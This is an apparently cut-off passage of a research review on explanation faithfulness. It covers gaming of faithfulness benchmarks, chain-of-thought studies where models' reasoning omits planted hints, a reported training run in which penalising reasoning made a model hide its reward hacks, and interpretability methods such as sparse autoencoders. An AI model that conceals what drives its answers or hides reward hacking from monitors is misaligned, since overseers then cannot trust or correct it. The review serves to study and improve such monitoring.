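Most of these results show what people could do, but tell us much less about what they have done. Hsia and colleagues built their wrapper and codes deliberately and report no competitor who used them. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of X-hacking in real research. Picard and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can favour a method, but not that anyone chose a baseline for that reason.

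The HotpotQA leaderboard is the only case here where scores may have drifted in ordinary competition. Its score measures agreement with annotators, so even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that faithfulness scores have drifted too.

If optimizing for faithfulness scores changed what they measure, the change would be hard to detect. Schuff and colleagues could compare joint F1 with people's ratings because they wanted to know what people thought. But people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, and the other automatic measures have their own problems. A lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness scores have kept their meaning.

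Researchers already optimize for these scores without any dishonest intent. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, a 2025 project that combines ten measures of faithfulness to train a system that produces explanations. This training rewards whatever raises the scores. It might produce more faithful explanations, but it might also raise the scores by exploiting weaknesses like those Hsia and colleagues exploited by hand.

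### Proposed remedies

One response is to make altered inputs less strange to the model. Hooker and colleagues proposed removing an explanation's highest-ranked features from all the training and test data, then training a new model and measuring how much worse it performs. Hsia and colleagues object that the new model is different from the one that needed explaining. It may learn to use features that the original ignored.

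Hase and colleagues instead suggested including randomly masked texts when training the original model, so that it learns to handle missing words. This makes a fall in confidence easier to interpret if the developer is honest, but it would not stop a dishonest developer from adding a wrapper after training. EVAL-X also relies on training with random masks, and it still accepted explanations that encoded the answer.

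Schuff and colleagues recommend using several scores without averaging them. A system would rank first unless another system did at least as well on every score and better on at least one. They expect this to discourage developers from pursuing one score at the expense of the rest. But when they ranked their 15 systems this way using the human measures, eight tied for first, including one that gave random answers alongside the correct sentences. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that a system can stay in the top group by doing well on a single measure.

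Combining several scores helps less when they share a weakness. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things, but the wrapper raised their sum because both depend on text with parts removed. A better combination would include tests that fail in different ways, such as a deletion test and an intervention on the model's internal state.

Researchers can also test the measures. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology and found that scores for saliency maps did not all measure the same kind of faithfulness. Chan and colleagues compared measures by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones. A measure that fails such a test is a poor choice for a leaderboard. Because a measure that passes could still fail once developers have optimised for it, Schuff and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically.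 They accept an initial period without validation for a new leaderboard, because there are not yet enough systems to compare.

Hsia and colleagues still see hope for measuring explanations. They compare the field with privacy research, where people proposed and criticised many formal definitions before settling on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. They also point out that a benchmark need not be perfect. Reducing errors on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision, even though accuracy doesn't capture everything people want from an image classifier. In their view, the whole purpose of a benchmark is for people to optimise a score within the rules, so the score has to be one they can raise only by making useful progress.

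The comparison with privacy is encouraging but may be too optimistic. Differential privacy succeeded by making one particular guarantee precise. If Shanklin and colleagues are right that faithfulness can mean several things, a single definition is unlikely to serve every use. A bank that must give reasons for refusing loans might still get a precise test of its own, if it first decides what it is claiming when it gives those reasons.

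## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

A chain of thought looks more like an explanation than a list of importance scores does. The model writes it in ordinary sentences before giving the answer, so the answer seems to follow from it. Barez and colleagues give an example that a teacher would accept as a pupil's working. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, the model writes that it needs the third side, calculates 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm.

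The way language models generate text is another reason to take the steps seriously. A model writes a small piece of text at a time, and everything it has written so far influences the next piece. Once it has written "13", it can use that number in the final sum. Models often solve more problems when they write out their steps, but the improvement alone doesn't show that they use what the steps mean. Barez and colleagues report that some models also solve more problems when they output meaningless dots before answering, because the extra text gives them more computation.

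### Four conditions for a faithful account

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an answer and correctly describes how they fit together. It doesn't have to record every internal operation. They divide this definition into four conditions, which the triangle problem can illustrate.

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If someone replaced "the third side is 13 cm" with "the third side is not 13 cm" and the model still answered 30 cm, the step would be irrelevant.
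- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written steps. Suppose the question includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model might write the same steps as before, copy 32 from the hint and give that as its answer. The steps would not be the real reason for it.
- Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical factor. A model that copied the 32 without mentioning the hint would fail this condition too.
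- Soundness: the steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as correct arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model calculates the third side as 16 and later adds 13 without comment. Its answer is right, but nobody could reach it by following the steps.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would reproduce its mistakes. Barez and colleagues accept this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. It is simpler to treat soundness as something people want from a model's reasoning and the other three as tests of whether the account is true. Barez and colleagues conclude that the model that switched from 16 to 13 also fails on causal relevance and completeness, because the 16 never entered the final sum and the text doesn't show where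 the 13 came from. But they note that the model's answer may still depend on the written steps, since even a faulty calculation can help it reach a conclusion.

A chain of thought can also meet one condition but fail another. For example, every step might influence the answer even though the chain omits the factor that mattered most. Much of the dispute over written reasoning is about what to call such cases.

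### Biased prompts, edited reasoning and planted hints

In the early tests, researchers changed either the prompt or the reasoning and observed how the answer changed. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

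The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of this test. If the reasoning were the only route from the question to the answer, a factor that never appears in the reasoning should not affect the answer. The test treats the reasoning as roughly constant because it never mentions the bias, with or without the reordering. But the biased models also wrote different arguments, so the bias could have affected the answers through the reasoning without being mentioned.

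Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the models still gave the same answer. An unchanged answer suggested that the model had not needed the reasoning. Answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. Within one family of models, they depended on it most at 13 billion parameters (weights), and less in both smaller and larger models.

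This result is hard to interpret because a model may be able to answer without written steps. If it can recall that the square root of 144 is 12, deleting the line "12 × 12 = 144" changes nothing. Such a model would look unfaithful because it is good at the task, which is the concern behind the title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. Barez and colleagues add that a model may reach an answer by several internal routes at once. If an edit blocks one route, another can still produce the answer, so a step that contributed can seem irrelevant. They also point out that edited reasoning can be an off-distribution input, so a changed answer is ambiguous in the same way as in the tests that delete words.

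Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted six kinds of hint in prompts containing multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or a block of data about the question that includes an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so greater length did not indicate a fuller account.

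### Adding 36 and 59

None of these tests involved looking inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another. When the model added 36 and 59, it combined features for calculation with features that worked like a lookup table, whose entries included "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

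The same researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that included an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended in 4. The attribution graph indicated that the model had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the hinted answer.

Barez and colleagues regard hidden shortcuts like the lookup table as the mildest kind of failure, in which the account leaves out information but is not false. That seems generous for 36 + 59, since carrying a digit is a different procedure from the one the researchers traced. But the model's description of its method came after the answer, so unlike a chain of thought, it could not have been part of the computation. The trigonometry case is more troubling because the derivation came before the answer and would have convinced a reader that the model had solved the problem. Both findings also depend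 on the accuracy of the attribution graphs, which needs separate evidence.

### Results from 2026

Models newer than those in these experiments mention hints more often on average, but they differ greatly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted the same six kinds of hint in 498 questions and tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer had the lowest acknowledgment rate, at 35.5%.

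In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Most users read the final answer and may never see the reasoning, so Young searched both texts for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
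| In neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained such a word in 93% of 819 cases, while its answers never did. So hiding the reasoning from users removes most of the evidence that a hint influenced the answer.

The reported share of cases with no mention of the hint is probably too low. The search words included "source" for hints hidden in data about the question and "pattern" for visual hints, and either word could easily appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. A model can also repeat the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, without any sign that the opinion affected it.

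Less public evidence exists for the strongest closed models, though TNW (2026) reported that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Why the figures vary so much

Published rates at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Barez and colleagues cite the 39% from Anthropic's researchers and 59% from a study by Chua and Evans, who also planted hints. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who used logic puzzles and found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Any faithfulness rate quoted for DeepSeek-R1 therefore needs a description of the hints used.

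The results also depend on how the reasoning is classified. Young ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that mentioned a professor, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance.

The results for those hints show that a classifier can contain an unstated definition of faithfulness. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the reasoning faithful in 53.9% of cases, but the keyword search in Young's second study found a word such as "professor" or "expert" in the reasoning about 97% of the time. The search detects whether the reasoning mentions the professor, while the judge had to decide whether it acknowledged the professor's influence. Acknowledging influence is much closer to what an explanation requires, but it is also much harder to settle from the text.

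Researchers also have to choose which cases to count, and most count only those in which the hint changed the answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67–76% of cases, and many failed to mention the hint in those cases. The omission may be harmless if the model ignored the hint, but if the model considered the hint and rejected it, the reasoning left something out. The answer is the same either way, so it can't show which happened.

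Better judges might not solve the problem, because the text may not contain the evidence they need. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that a judge reading only the text of a Qwen model's reasoning averaged about 0.58 across five datasets, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector that read the model's internal states did considerably better.

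### Whether an incomplete account is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. These tests add a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. A language model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any written account must leave most of it out. Reasoning that omits the professor's opinion could still describe other parts of the computation correctly. Reasoning that mentions the opinion would also pass the test even if the opinion had not decided the answer.

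They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, the hint test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed.

- They replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the chains passed in many settings, and 60% in the most favourable one.
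- They altered the model's parameters so that it unlearned one reasoning step at a time, and counted the chain as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way passed in every setting.

Both of these tests measure causal relevance, while a planted hint tests completeness, so their disagreement is unsurprising and doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. The results support Zaman and Srivastava's request that researchers report several measures. They give weaker support to the claim that individual chains explain their answers, because a chain can contain a step that affected the answer and still leave out the hint.

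Their next argument concerns chance. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, it should sometimes include the hint when it answers the same question again. They generated 128 chains for each question and calculated

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is how many of them mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The result is the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. When the hint cited a professor, this probability reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. It barely rose as k increased for hints in hidden data or visual markers.

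This measure overstates how faithful the reasoning is for a user who sees only one chain. If 10 chains out of 100 mention the hint, faithful@16 is about 0.84, but that user has a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the charge of cherry-picking and reply that if models mentioned hints at random, the curves should rise for every kind of hint. But a curve also stays flat when the chance of a mention is close to zero, so the flat curves don't rule out randomness. The measure does show that some of these models can mention the professor.

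Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question and x′ the same question with a hint. Let c and c′ be the chains that the model writes for each, and p the probability that it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers took the reasoning the model had written with the hint present and attached it to the question without the hint. When the hint cited a professor, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and was not just added after the model had chosen. This also confirms the gap in the logic of the biased-prompt test, since a factor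 can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. Results for two larger models were more mixed, and for one of them, hints in hidden data produced a negative indirect effect.

The same finding could also arise if the professor's opinion leads the model to build a case for option B, and that case then makes B more likely. The reasoning would influence the answer, but a reader still wouldn't learn why the model argued for B. In the cases that hint tests count, the answer changed when researchers added the hint, so the hint is the one factor they know made a difference. Any explanation of the answer that leaves out the hint is seriously incomplete.

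Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention the hint is not enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, but they don't claim that all chains are faithful. They report that the language model they used to judge whether each chain mentioned the hint agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time but missed about two-thirds of the chains that did mention it. When they repeated the other two tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions did not change.

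Another objection is that people rationalise too, so it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Barez and colleagues answer that people's accounts of important matters are checked against documents and other evidence, while developers often use chains of thought without such checks. Training can also teach a model to conceal a goal. Researchers can examine a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person, so the higher standard is at least partly achievable.

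### Reasoning that is informative without being complete

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) argues that a chain of thought may be informative even if it is not a complete account of the model's reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model does not need to write down a hint that it can use immediately, and Anthropic's hints were that simple. If a task is too complex to do without notes, some trace of it should appear on the scratchpad. METR suggests that planning sabotage would often be this complex.

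To test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a piece of Latin text plus 4,002. METR paired the clues with hard maths problems whose whole-number answers were difficult to guess. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

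That near-perfect result depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness, which requires a chain either to show every major step or to acknowledge the clue. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the chain attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. It counts as faithful because it shows all the arithmetic. Under the strict definition, which requires the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The dream story misstates the source of the answer, which an auditor would most want to know, although an auditor who read the story would investigate.

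METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect that a model had used a clue, given the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue itself. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. Even for the simplest clues, which the reasoning often failed to acknowledge, it flagged about 99%.

This is good evidence that incomplete reasoning can still reveal that a model used a clue, but the test was easier than real monitoring would be. In the runs with clues, the model could not solve the problems on its own, while in the runs without clues, it had solved the same problem at least once before. The detector could therefore look for failed attempts followed by a sudden correct answer. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often. Misbehaviour might also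 be rare in practice. If it occurred in one run in 1,000, a detector with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

### Predicting what a model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests based on tricks and errors become less informative as models improve, because strong models make fewer of the mistakes the tests rely on. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company states that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour.

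In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about another patient in the data who differs in at most two respects, such as age. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

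(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy. Averaged over five predictors, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores of 11% to 37%. The researchers mainly studied explanations written for users, but reached the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning instead.

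Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help only because they are sensible accounts of the topic. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger. So a model's explanation seems to contain some information about that model that an outsider could not work out from the answer.

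Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Anyone who saw only the first scenario would have no reason to doubt GPT-5.2's explanation.

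Successful prediction doesn't establish faithfulness in Barez and colleagues' sense, because an explanation can predict every output and still misdescribe how the model works. The experiment also covers only yes-or-no decisions based on a short list of facts, and even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Still, it tests whether an explanation applies beyond the case at hand, which an unrelated rationalisation would do only by luck. It is the best evidence so far that models' accounts of themselves contain real information. Being able to predict the model's decisions may matter more than knowing the mechanism to a patient who wants to know whether a different test result would have changed the decision.

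### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

All of these results describe reasoning as it was when researchers tested it. Goodhart's law suggests that written reasoning could become less informative if developers train models to make it look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google saw this happen. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high grade without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning.

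*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored the model by counting open discussion of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

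Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But the affected run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the size of the effect might be different elsewhere. At the end of the affected run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

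This fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. At first, the model's reasoning mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so these mentions were a useful measure. The penalty then applied to the mentions, and the model could avoid it by leaving them out while still taking shortcuts. A test of the reasoning at the start of training would have given a favourable result that no longer held at the end. Barez and colleagues cite other experiments in which developers rewarded models for passing a check on their reasoning, and the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still gaming their tasks.

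Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure may remain. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, relays a warning from safety researchers that the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the final answer. Training a model to give answers that people like can therefore unintentionally change its reasoning.

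Developers could instead reward models for disclosing what influenced them. Zaman and Srivastava warn against doing this with planted hints, because training might make models mention hints more often without making their reasoning reflect what drives their decisions. A model could learn to write that it had noticed the professor's suggestion whenever a professor appeared in the question, whether or not the suggestion affected its answer. It would then score close to 100% on the hint test, even though its reasoning would explain no more than before.

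## Whether descriptions of a model's internals can be trusted

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer, so some researchers study the computation itself. They can record the model's activations, but these are long lists of numbers that readers can't interpret until a person or another program describes them in words, and the description can be wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

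Most numbers in an activation respond to several unrelated things, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. According to a popular hypothesis, models store concepts as directions, which are patterns across all the numbers. A model could then store more concepts than there are numbers in the activation, as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. It approximates an activation x as

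x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a learned direction and each z is how strongly it is active, which is zero for most directions. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is a penalty for using many directions at once. Researchers usually report how well the rebuilding works as

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

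where x̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many activations. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The directions have no labels at this stage. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. They can then test the label by checking whether a language model can use it to predict which other texts activate the direction.

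Neither step guarantees a true label. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from a few directions, whether or not anyone can interpret them. The labelling test can't distinguish what a direction represents from something that often appears alongside it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld, traces this weakness to OpenAI's original work on automatic labels. Suppose a direction responds to deadlines, and most of the deadlines in the test texts appear in emails. The label "emails" would score well on those texts but fail to predict the direction's response to a deadline in a novel. Even a correct label for what activates a direction doesn't show how the model uses it.

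Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the rebuilding step on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

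In an easier test, where all 3,200 directions were equally common, the fourth type of autoencoder found 99.9% of them. Another type found only three, though it explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder's accuracy at rebuilding its input is therefore weak evidence that it has found the directions a model uses.

### Controls with random networks

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers can't check a method's results against them. They can instead run the method on an untrained network and see whether the results differ from those for the trained model, much as others did with saliency maps for image classifiers.

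In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model label 100 directions from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where fresh random noise replaced every word of the input.

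The labels for the random networks may still have been correct. A random network receives real words and can pass information about them from layer to layer, so "Tuesday" is an accurate label for a direction that responds to that word. Heap and colleagues found that directions in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The label scores did not reflect this difference. They claim that a high average score does not show that autoencoders learn anything extra from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing extra.

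*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper lists similar false alarms in AI research and proposes a test against random networks. If a method is run on B random copies of a network, the p-value is

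p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

The paper applies this test to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters.

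In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The input representations of the words already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the final layer. The model had learned some geography in those layers, but comparing the probes only with guessing would have overstated how much, because much of the information was already in the input.

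If a probe does no better on a trained network than on a random one, the trained network may still contain the information. The word "terrible" suggests a bad review, for example, so a probe can pick up on it whether or not the layers above have learned anything. Even if the probe does better on the trained network, that shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### Changing an internal state

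Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their attribution graph, the kind of map they also used to trace how the model added 36 and 59, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model had first identified the state and then recalled its capital, but it might have linked Dallas directly to Austin without using the Texas feature.

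Researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had been irrelevant, the answer should have stayed the same. This is a stronger test than predicting which texts activate a feature, because it requires using the label to predict what the model will do next.

However, the features belong to a surrogate model, not to Claude itself. *Circuit Tracing* explains that the researchers build the surrogate by replacing some of the model's parts with a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable component trained to imitate them. They then trace the graph through the surrogate. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a local version that adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong. This version reproduces the original outputs by construction, so the match is no evidence that the readable parts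 are accurate.

A surrogate can also produce the same output as the model through different computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations that gave the same results. The usual penalty for using many features encouraged this, because the one-step version can incur a lower penalty than a faithful multi-step one.

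That flaw would hide intermediate steps, so it probably does not explain a graph that shows Texas between Dallas and Austin. It is a better reason to doubt a graph that shows no intermediate step. The Dallas result is also somewhat less open to doubt because the final answer came from Claude, not from the surrogate. Šekrst and Geld argue that a surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that the real model then failed to show. They conclude that intervention reduces the problem but does not remove it.

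Interventions can also succeed too easily. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that replaces parts of the activation for "Paris" with parts of the one for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed or restricted some parameters at random values.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
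|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions completely random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Inputs that activate each direction mostly set at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of autoencoder, and the editing scores vary with the number of directions active at once. Mainly the second row supports the claim, emphasised by Korznikov and colleagues, that the random baselines match trained autoencoders. In that row, directions could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. The stricter controls did clearly worse on both measures, though still surprisingly well.

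The editing procedure searches more than 70,000 directions for a combination that produces the desired change, and it can often find one even when the directions are random. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited part of the activation affects the output, but not that each direction is a concept the model uses. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers chose the features by their labels, so the result is better evidence that those labels were right.

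### When several explanations fit one network

Two different explanations can pass the same intervention test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The network has two routes from input to output, and either alone is enough to produce the output.

A common test of an explanation is to switch off every unit it leaves out and see whether the output changes. A more demanding test is to set X to 0, force one unit to 1, and compare the network's output with what the explanation predicts. The network always outputs 1 in that case.

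| Explanation | Switch off the other units | Force A to 1 | Force B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Only B matters | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Both matter | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three explanations pass the common test. Preferring the simplest one would rule out the only explanation that passes the other tests. It also wouldn't help us choose between A and B, which play identical roles.

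In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found that several sets of units could reproduce the same behaviour. They also found that a single set could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network under intervention.

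These networks are far smaller than a language model, so the results do not show how often the problem arises in practice. But large models also have redundant routes. When someone disables a part that seemed important, other parts compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. The toy example has a solution because its designer knew which units to force. In a large model, researchers would first have to discover which interventions distinguish the candidate explanations. Until then, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.

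### Describing activations in English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that skips the separate labelling step (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in a few short passages. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone.

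The training signal is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward to descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Nothing in this objective requires the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the rebuilding continued to improve. Two additions keep it in English:

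- A warm start: before the main training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation.
- A penalty: during the main training, the verbalizer loses reward if its choice of words drifts too far from what it learned in the warm start.

To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

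The method explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in three Claude models, so the remaining error was 20–40% of what the reconstructor would get by always guessing the average. After the warm start alone, the figure was typically 0.3 to 0.4. A summary of what the model has just read can therefore reach around half of the final score. Opus wrote these summaries from a prompt that also included an instruction to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, so the verbalizer first learned to describe a model's thoughts from Opus's guesses about them.

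Further training to optimise the rebuilding score made the descriptions more informative on five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain. Some of the gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The quality of the writing declined, and the verbalizer continued to make false claims about the input text at a substantial and roughly constant rate. Goodhart's law would lead one to expect this gap between the rebuilding score and the goal of reliable descriptions.

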